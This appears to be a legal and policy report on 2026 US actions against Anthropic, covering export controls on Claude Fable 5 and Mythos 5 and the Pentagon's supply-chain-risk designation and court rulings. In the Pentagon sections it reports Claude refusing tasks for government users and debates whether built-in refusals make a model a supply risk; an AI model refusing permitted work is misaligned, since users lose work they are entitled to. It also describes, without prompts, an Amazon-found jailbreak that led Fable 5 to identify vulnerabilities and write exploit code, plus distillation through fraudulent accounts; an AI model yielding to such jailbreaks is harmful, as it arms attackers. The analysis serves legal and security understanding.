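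The third letter ended the licence requirement conditionally. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Anthropic therefore freed two models from the requirement partly by making promises about models it had not yet released. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

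### The security case

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted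 the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

There was a reasonable case for acting fast. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters, so a jailbreak that went further than Amazon's might have given that ability to anyone with an account.

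But Anthropic has good evidence that this particular jailbreak did not. It tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Chinese intelligence officer would not have needed Fable 5 for that task. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon found, not what someone might have found next.

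Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published evidence of a serious flaw in them, though even strong safeguards can have one.

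Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. An order to send cybersecurity requests to an older model in the meantime would have reduced the risk without cutting off translators and accountants. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies of this kind. The shutdown also hampered defenders. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating. On the public evidence, officials had good reason to demand a quick fix, but not to cut off every foreign user.

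### The two legal grounds

Commerce first cited its power over emerging technologies, in section 4817(b)(1) of title 50. The text on FindLaw allows "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a licence. This is good support for acting by letter, but the provision applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that identification process includes a public comment period.

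On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public process. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not answer the question about this section. The government could argue that interim controls would be useless if it had to collect comments first. That makes practical sense, but the section's text ties even interim controls to technology that officials have already identified.

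The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in a country such as China or Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited this risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

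The best reply is that users can easily hide who they are. A Russian officer could evade a control limited to Russia by opening an account through a front company in Brazil. This justifies some controls on other countries. It does less to explain why a Canadian programmer in Toronto needed a licence and an American programmer did not, since the officer could pay either of them.

Both grounds also require an export, and Commerce's older opinions did not treat remote use of software as one. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transfers the letter covered: sending the model out of the United States, sending it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Answering a prompt does not clearly fit any of these. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*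 observes that the rules were designed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, whereas the model was a continuously available service.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible response that anyone who can ask a model enough questions can extract it through distillation, which means training a rival model on its outputs. The essay compares this with object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. BIS also said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

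The essay is less persuasive when it suggests that Fable 5 might fall outside the EAR as widely disseminated software, because customers never receive the software, but its argument on the main question is sound. Commerce would have had a much easier case if it had limited the letter to the weights or to users in the listed countries.

### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, and Anthropic was not a party to it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal district court in Washington, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek an injunction.

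MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. Legion claimed that the models were "informational materials", which the sanctions statute exempts. That was probably its weaker argument, because Commerce had relied on the export act, which has no such exemption.

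Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion then dropped the suit, and *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed the dismissal on 31 July. The court therefore did not decide in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* whether access to a model is an export. The next challenge may end the same way, since the government can usually lift a control faster than a court can rule on it.

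### How little the courts can review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. It can argue that the agency ignored evidence, gave inadequate reasons or skipped public comment. Congress has ruled out most such challenges to export controls. Section 4821 of title 50, reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 4821* (2024), exempts export control functions from the act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The National Academies described a similar exemption in the export law of 1979.

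A company can still make two kinds of claim: that the agency violated the Constitution, for example by restricting protected speech, or that it acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it. A federal appeals court recognised both kinds under the 1979 law in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992). The second is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

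Anthropic's best factual argument, that eight other models could do the same thing, would have helped little in court. It shows that the decision was unwise or unfair, and section 4821 mostly bars judges from reviewing decisions on those grounds. A court could at least consider the argument that answering a prompt is not an export, because it concerns the limits of Commerce's power.

A company can also appeal most BIS actions inside the department, normally within 45 days. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, so it is of little use against a letter signed by his superior. The company has more protection against civil penalties, because it is entitled to a formal hearing on the record before BIS can impose one.

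### What control costs

The first burden is getting licences. Anthropic had to file applications through BIS's online portal and refer to the letter in each one. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review export licence applications, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had been processing them more slowly since the start of 2025. A licence normally names the recipients, which is workable for a sale to ten foreign banks but not for a public chatbot.

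Checking customers' citizenship is also difficult. An internet address or a payment card suggests where a customer is, but not which passport she holds. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Asking every user for a passport would drive some of them away and create a valuable database for hackers to steal.

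The company also has to limit which of its own staff can access controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards. An employer can't avoid the problem by hiring only citizens, because federal law generally forbids discrimination based on citizenship. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks discriminated against some non-citizen workers.

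Some customers will not come back after a control ends. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own products, even if these are inferior. HSF Kramer advises businesses to make contingency plans for suddenly losing access to American models. A foreign bank that follows this advice will give some of its work to a second supplier, so the developer will lose revenue even if Commerce never sends another letter.

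Penalties are the largest risk. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government adjusts the fixed amount for inflation, so it may have changed. Ten violations, each involving a $1 million transaction, could bring civil penalties of up to $20 million. BIS can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

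Export control violations can lead to large penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed. According to Miller & Chevalier, the company's compliance staff had used the wrong legal test for equipment assembled in South Korea. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, faced combined civil and criminal penalties of $140 million in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university that was using an alias.

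For a chatbot, the fixed amount of about $374,000 per violation matters more than the value of the transaction, since a subscription may cost only $20 a month. It is unclear how BIS would count violations, but if each foreign user were one violation, the maximum penalty for 1,000 users would be about $374 million. The size of the possible penalty helps explain why Anthropic shut off its models instead of continuing to answer prompts and arguing later that they were not exports.

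### What the company gains

Controlled status makes it a crime to wilfully take the technology abroad without a licence. This adds less when the technology is stolen, because stealing trade secrets is already a crime. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over confidential AI files, and prosecutors did not need an export charge. Export law is more useful where theft is hard to prove, for instance when a departing researcher has permission to keep a copy of the weights and takes it to a new employer in Shanghai. She would need a licence if the weights were controlled, but might not if they were EAR99.

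The second benefit is confidentiality. Section 4820 of title 50 generally requires the government to withhold licence applications and related records from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. A developer can describe its model and customers to BIS without competitors getting the file through a freedom of information request. Congress can still obtain the records, and the law does not prevent leaks. Bloomberg published the first Anthropic letter four days after the company received it.

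Controls also give a company a legal reason to refuse a foreign government that demands its technology. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. A developer whose model is export-controlled can answer that US law forbids the transfer without a licence. The Commission does not have to accept this, and it can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The licence requirement protects the company better when a government asks for the weights as a condition of an optional deal, because the company can attribute its refusal to US law and stay on good terms with that government.

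### Whether controls stop distillation

Export controls appeal most to a developer when foreign rivals are copying its model through its public service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might reach in a few weeks.

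A licence requirement would not have made those accounts easier to find. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and those behind the accounts got round the ban by hiding their identities. They could get round an export control the same way unless the company verified customers' identities, which it could do without a control. The rival can also pay an American intermediary to ask the questions and pass on the answers. It's doubtful that sending ordinary answers abroad is an export, so the intermediary may not be breaking export law.

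If access to a model counts as an export, a developer that unknowingly serves a disguised Chinese account may itself have violated export controls and could face a civil penalty. The Chinese rival behind the account is beyond the reach of American courts.

Switching a model off for everyone stops distillation, but few developers would do that. More promising measures are limits on how much an account can ask, detection of similar questions across many accounts, and identity checks for heavy users. The government could help more by putting known distillers on the Entity List. S&P Global reported in July that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

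### What controlled status does not provide

Export control gives a developer no immunity from ordinary lawsuits. A person injured by a controlled model's dangerous advice can still sue, and the limited protections for government contractors do not apply to commercial sales. Customers may also sue over a shutdown. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, although it sued the government instead. A developer could argue that the law forbade it to perform the contract, but that defence would be weaker against American customers, whom the June letter did not cover.

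A licence requirement does not oblige the government to defend the company's systems, though the government may choose to warn of an attack or send experts. In June, Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff, a significant amount of computing, early access to important new models, and its threat reports before publication. Its announcement lists no matching promise from the government.

Export controls also give the company no exclusive rights. Unlike a patent, which lets its owner stop competitors from using an invention, a licence requirement restricts only the exporter. Rivals can still build a model with the same abilities, and a letter to one company may even help them. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to similarly control other models with comparable cyber capabilities, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 abroad while Fable 5 was unavailable.

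### Preparing for a letter

Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. A developer about to release a model with strong cyber capabilities should assume it could receive a letter, even if it has cooperated.

The developer's most useful preparation is a way to cut off some users without cutting off all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Business customers could certify which of their staff are US persons, and individuals could verify their status through an outside firm that keeps the documents. If a letter came, the developer could keep the model available to these users. For its own staff, the developer should keep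 a current list of the foreign employees who can reach each model and a draft licence application for those needed to repair it. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for their exemption.

The developer also needs a replacement ready for everyone else. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic already sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the same mechanism could move whole groups of users. Customer contracts should permit a suspension on government orders and specify the substitute model and who gets a refund. If 90 minutes is a realistic deadline, the company should run a drill to test whether it can meet it, including on the cloud platforms that resell its models. Someone with authority to act has to be reachable, even on a Friday evening.

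Evidence about the danger is worth preparing too, even though a court may never weigh it, because officials will. Anthropic needed time to show that weaker models could match what Amazon had found. A developer can keep a standard set of comparison models ready so that it can run such a test within hours. Anthropic and its partners have also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
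- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

A score can help determine whether a restriction is justified only if the government accepts the scale. The developer should therefore try to agree with CAISI before release on which scores would justify a warning, a partial restriction or a full suspension.

If a letter arrives anyway, negotiation is likely to work faster than a lawsuit. HSF Kramer draws this lesson from the June case, and the dates support it, but one case is weak evidence. The company should ask Commerce in writing for the facts behind the decision, the conditions for lifting it and a date for review. It should also ask for a narrower control, limited to certain countries or functions. Any promises it makes in return should have an end date, because Commerce can cite a broken promise as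 a reason to reimpose the control. Meanwhile, its lawyers should prepare a complaint that focuses on the limits of Commerce's authority, and file any internal appeal within the 45 days even if the talks are going well.

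## When the government and the company disagree

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other. The court records show that the government can act quickly when negotiations fail, and that a lawsuit may do little to save the contract.

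### From a contract term to an exclusion

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

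Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

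Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Events then moved quickly:

- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused.
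- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- 4 March: Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter about the designation the same day.
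- 5 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeal court's chronology, dates this order to 6 March.
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody can check the larger estimates against what happened, because an injunction blocked most of the measures within weeks.

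### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each separately because Congress sent disputes under the newer one directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The San Francisco order and the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) set out the statutes' terms.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
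|---|---|---|
| Origin | A Pentagon power that Congress created after concerns raised in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of an IT product |
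| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials, a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and an explanation to Congress | A written statement of which purchasing actions the agency may take |
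| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

Under the 2018 act, an agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and can stop its other contractors from using that supplier for the agency's work. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but it does not cover other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business.

### The San Francisco ruling

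Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. By the summer, both sides had agreed that she could decide the case on the written record, the legal journalist Roger Parloff reported. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in the four-page memorandum justifying the designation that the risk had grown as Anthropic became hostile "through the press". Yet the two limits had applied for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and raised no supply-chain concern.

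The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports this, because he tied the threat to a contract term. But government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said. Lin concluded from this that accepting the term would not have protected the company either.

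The judge also held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also failed to follow the procedure. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The letters to Congress did not say which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic had no chance before the designation to correct factual errors, including the claim that it could disable Claude during an operation.

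Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic was the weakest of the measures, and the government conceded that the order had no statutory basis. Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears. Officials had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and after the designation they discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin also found too little evidence that some agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had made final decisions to drop the company. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still lawfully choose another supplier.

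### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeal court refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and reports its view that intervening would have meant managing military purchases during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

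Much of the case depended on two verbs in the 2018 act, which covers a person who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Under that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so a developer can pose a supply-chain risk by openly training its model to refuse certain tasks.

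The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

The evidence for these points is fairly thin. The best-documented refusals, at the CDC, involved the standard commercial version of Claude. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a software supplier about Claude's use. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he didn't object to it. Still, even without proof of sabotage, a military customer has reason to worry about a product that may refuse an order.

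The judges pressed this point at the hearing in May. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rivals' models are just as opaque, so this does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The government's lawyer gave a more specific reason, a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

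The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). On due process, it found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly, explained its reasons and given it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the determination only on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. The Pentagon did not reaffirm its decision until 3 June, which led the company to file a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

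### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the act was about "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a product. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that she found the law's history concerned hostile states, not contractors openly enforcing their own terms. She warned that under the majority's definition, a company becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

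The wording gives each side some support. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples before it. Henderson's reading is more convincing. Most software licences forbid some uses, so if forbidding a use is enough to "deny" it, the definition excludes very few suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for preferring a dictionary to Congress's own account of the threat.

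The best argument for the majority is practical. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government, argued that a supplier's power to withhold access or set conditions on it can endanger an operation even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That is true, but the Pentagon could have reduced the danger by buying from someone else. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the Pentagon's choice with simply winding down its relationship with the company.

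The government replied in the San Francisco case that its ordinary purchasing powers would not stop contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has barred. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard version of Claude. The government's argument about subcontractors was therefore stronger than her ruling suggests, although Michael did not make it in his memorandum.

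### Why the results differ

The courts split partly because they applied statutes with different wording. But the D.C. Circuit also gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement on national security, while Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. They disagreed, too, about whether notice after the decision was enough.

Some of the measures in the San Francisco case were harder to defend. A disagreement over a Pentagon contract might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why an aircraft maker could not use it in its accounts department.

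The two rulings can be in effect at the same time. Under the 2018 act, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, as GSA's October agreement shows, and defence contractors can use it in unrelated business.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

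By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These show that the court is willing to do so, but they are weak evidence of the odds without a count of the petitions it refused. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges suspend it.

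The government appealed against the temporary injunction in the San Francisco case on 2 April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the ruling from Washington. A final injunction would probably make that appeal pointless. Lin refused the government's request to delay the final injunction by a week. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the August ruling, which it normally has 60 days from the entry of judgment to do.

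### Moving to other suppliers

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models. Vincent reports that Michael said the work on Palantir and its Maven system had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of September. The 90 per cent figure is the Pentagon's own estimate, and Michael did not say how the Pentagon measured it.

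The 180 days ran out in early September, and even a determined customer had not quite finished by then. Anthropic had won in San Francisco, but the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled. A victory there would have come too late for Anthropic to keep most of the work.

Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind. That is a good reason to add suppliers but not to exclude one, since keeping Claude alongside the new models would have made the Pentagon even less dependent on any single supplier. But a second supplier does weaken the first one's bargaining position, so the Pentagon will find it easier to drop the next developer that refuses a term.

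### Other tools the government has

The government's simplest option is to end the contract. Termination for convenience can take only days under an ordinary contract, and the company does not recover the profit it expected. The company can claim money in the Court of Federal Claims, but it is unlikely to get the contract back. Claims under an other transaction agreement are less predictable because they depend more on the agreement's wording.

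The government can also suspend or debar a company. Debarment stops the company from winning federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The company normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before debarment, but a suspension can take effect immediately. Officials need grounds such as fraud or a serious breach of contract, and refusing a new contract term does not obviously qualify.

Withdrawing clearances can stop classified work faster than any of these tools. If agencies suspend individual engineers' clearances, the company may have nobody to maintain the model, even if its facility clearance is still valid. Under *Egan*, courts rarely review such decisions. The San Francisco order mentions no attempt to withdraw Anthropic's clearance. Withdrawing clearances to win an argument over contract terms would also hurt the government, which would lose the people who can fix its system.

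### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying.

Hegseth's threat to use the act counted against the government in Lin's court, although it did not strictly contradict the designation. The government could depend on the company's product and still distrust the company, but it would then have to explain why it wanted more of the product.

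Most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary. A 2018 law extended them to 30 September 2025, so an order issued under them after that date depends on a later extension. A company that receives such an order should first check whether that extension exists.

Nobody knows whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to remove a developer's usage limits. Commerce's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits on military use were regular terms and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude. But Commerce can override these grounds for rejection, and in early 2026 the limits were purely contractual, so the government could have demanded the existing model on different terms. An order to retrain the model so that it refuses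 less would be harder to defend, since it would require the company to make a new product and might compel speech.

### What the company can do

Negotiation is the cheapest option, and it can continue even after a designation, as Michael's email of 4 March shows. The D.C. Circuit said the dispute began with the two limits, so a developer should find out whether the customer objects to the limit itself or to the company's role in enforcing it. Michael complained that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon asked for permission in real time. A procedure that did not involve the company during an operation might have addressed this complaint.

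A company can also legally refuse the terms, with immediate effect, but it may lose more than the contract. Amodei's offer to help with the move did not prevent the exclusion, although it later helped persuade Lin that the Pentagon had a less drastic option.

A bid protest is a formal objection to how an agency ran a competition or made an award. GAO decides most protests within 100 days, and a protest filed quickly enough usually pauses the award, but GAO can only recommend a remedy. It normally does not review the award of other transaction agreements, though it will consider whether the agency was entitled to use one. Judges have disagreed about how far the Court of Federal Claims' power to review these agreements extends. A protest is useful to a developer that lost an ordinary competition unfairly, but it would have been of little use to Anthropic because only the D.C. Circuit can review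 an exclusion under the 2018 act.

A court can act quickly if the judge sees an urgent harm. Anthropic got its first injunction in 17 days, but its case in Washington took 200 days and ended in defeat. The practical outcome came before a final ruling, as it did with the export letter in June, a type of decision that courts have even less power to review. A lawsuit is more useful for protecting the rest of the business. Anthropic's San Francisco case probably saved more revenue than the Pentagon contract was worth, because it stopped the ban from spreading to contractors' other work.

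| Tool | Speed | Court review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ends the contract | Days | Mostly claims for money afterwards | The company loses future work, and the government has to replace the model |
| Government suspends or debars | Immediate for suspension, at least a month for debarment | Yes, in a district court | The company loses new work across the government |
| Government excludes a supply-chain risk | Four days from announcement to determination in Anthropic's case | Yes, but the court depends on the statute | The company loses defence work and trust |
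| Government withdraws clearances | Immediate | Very little | Classified work stops for both sides |
| Government uses the Defense Production Act | Days or weeks | Possible, but untested for a model's usage limits | The company loses control of its terms, and the government risks a long lawsuit |
| Company negotiates | Days to months | None needed | It may have to weaken its limits |
| Company refuses | Immediate | None unless the government retaliates | It loses the contract and perhaps other customers |
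| Company protests an award | Up to 100 days at GAO | Also possible in the Court of Federal Claims | Legal fees and strained relations |
| Company sues | Weeks for an injunction, months for a ruling | The court may defer heavily on national security | Legal fees, and its emails may become public |

### What to settle before signing

Most of these tools are harder to use fairly once a war or a news story has raised the stakes. A developer should agree on the following while both sides still want the deal:

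- The contract should list the tasks the model will refuse, with test results for the version the customer will receive. The customer can then decide whether to accept those refusals, and will find it harder to call them a hidden danger later.
- A named official and a named executive should decide disputed uses, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours. The contract must say whether the use continues in the meantime. A company that cannot accept continued use, even for a day, should say so before the military relies on the model.
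- If the relationship ends, the company should keep supplying a fixed version at an agreed price while the customer moves. Six months was barely enough for the Pentagon, so nine is more realistic. This also weakens any later claim that the customer had to act urgently, and fits the ban in NSPM-11 on suppliers disabling models without approval.
- The Pentagon should promise written notice and 30 days to fix a problem before it excludes the company. It probably cannot sign away its emergency powers, but the promise would give a court a less intrusive measure to point to.
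- Agreements with prime contractors should state what happens to the model if the government excludes its developer, including who pays for the replacement.
- The company should put its standard usage limits in its ordinary terms of sale for all government customers. Limits that it writes for one buyer in the middle of an argument would be weaker grounds for rejecting a priority order.
- Both sides should decide who may speak publicly about the negotiations. The company should not give up its right to discuss AI policy, but it can agree to keep draft terms and private meetings confidential for a fixed period.
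- One person should keep every draft and email. Anthropic used the Pentagon's friendly messages to challenge the claim that it was a hostile supplier, and the government could have used an angry one from Amodei just as effectively.
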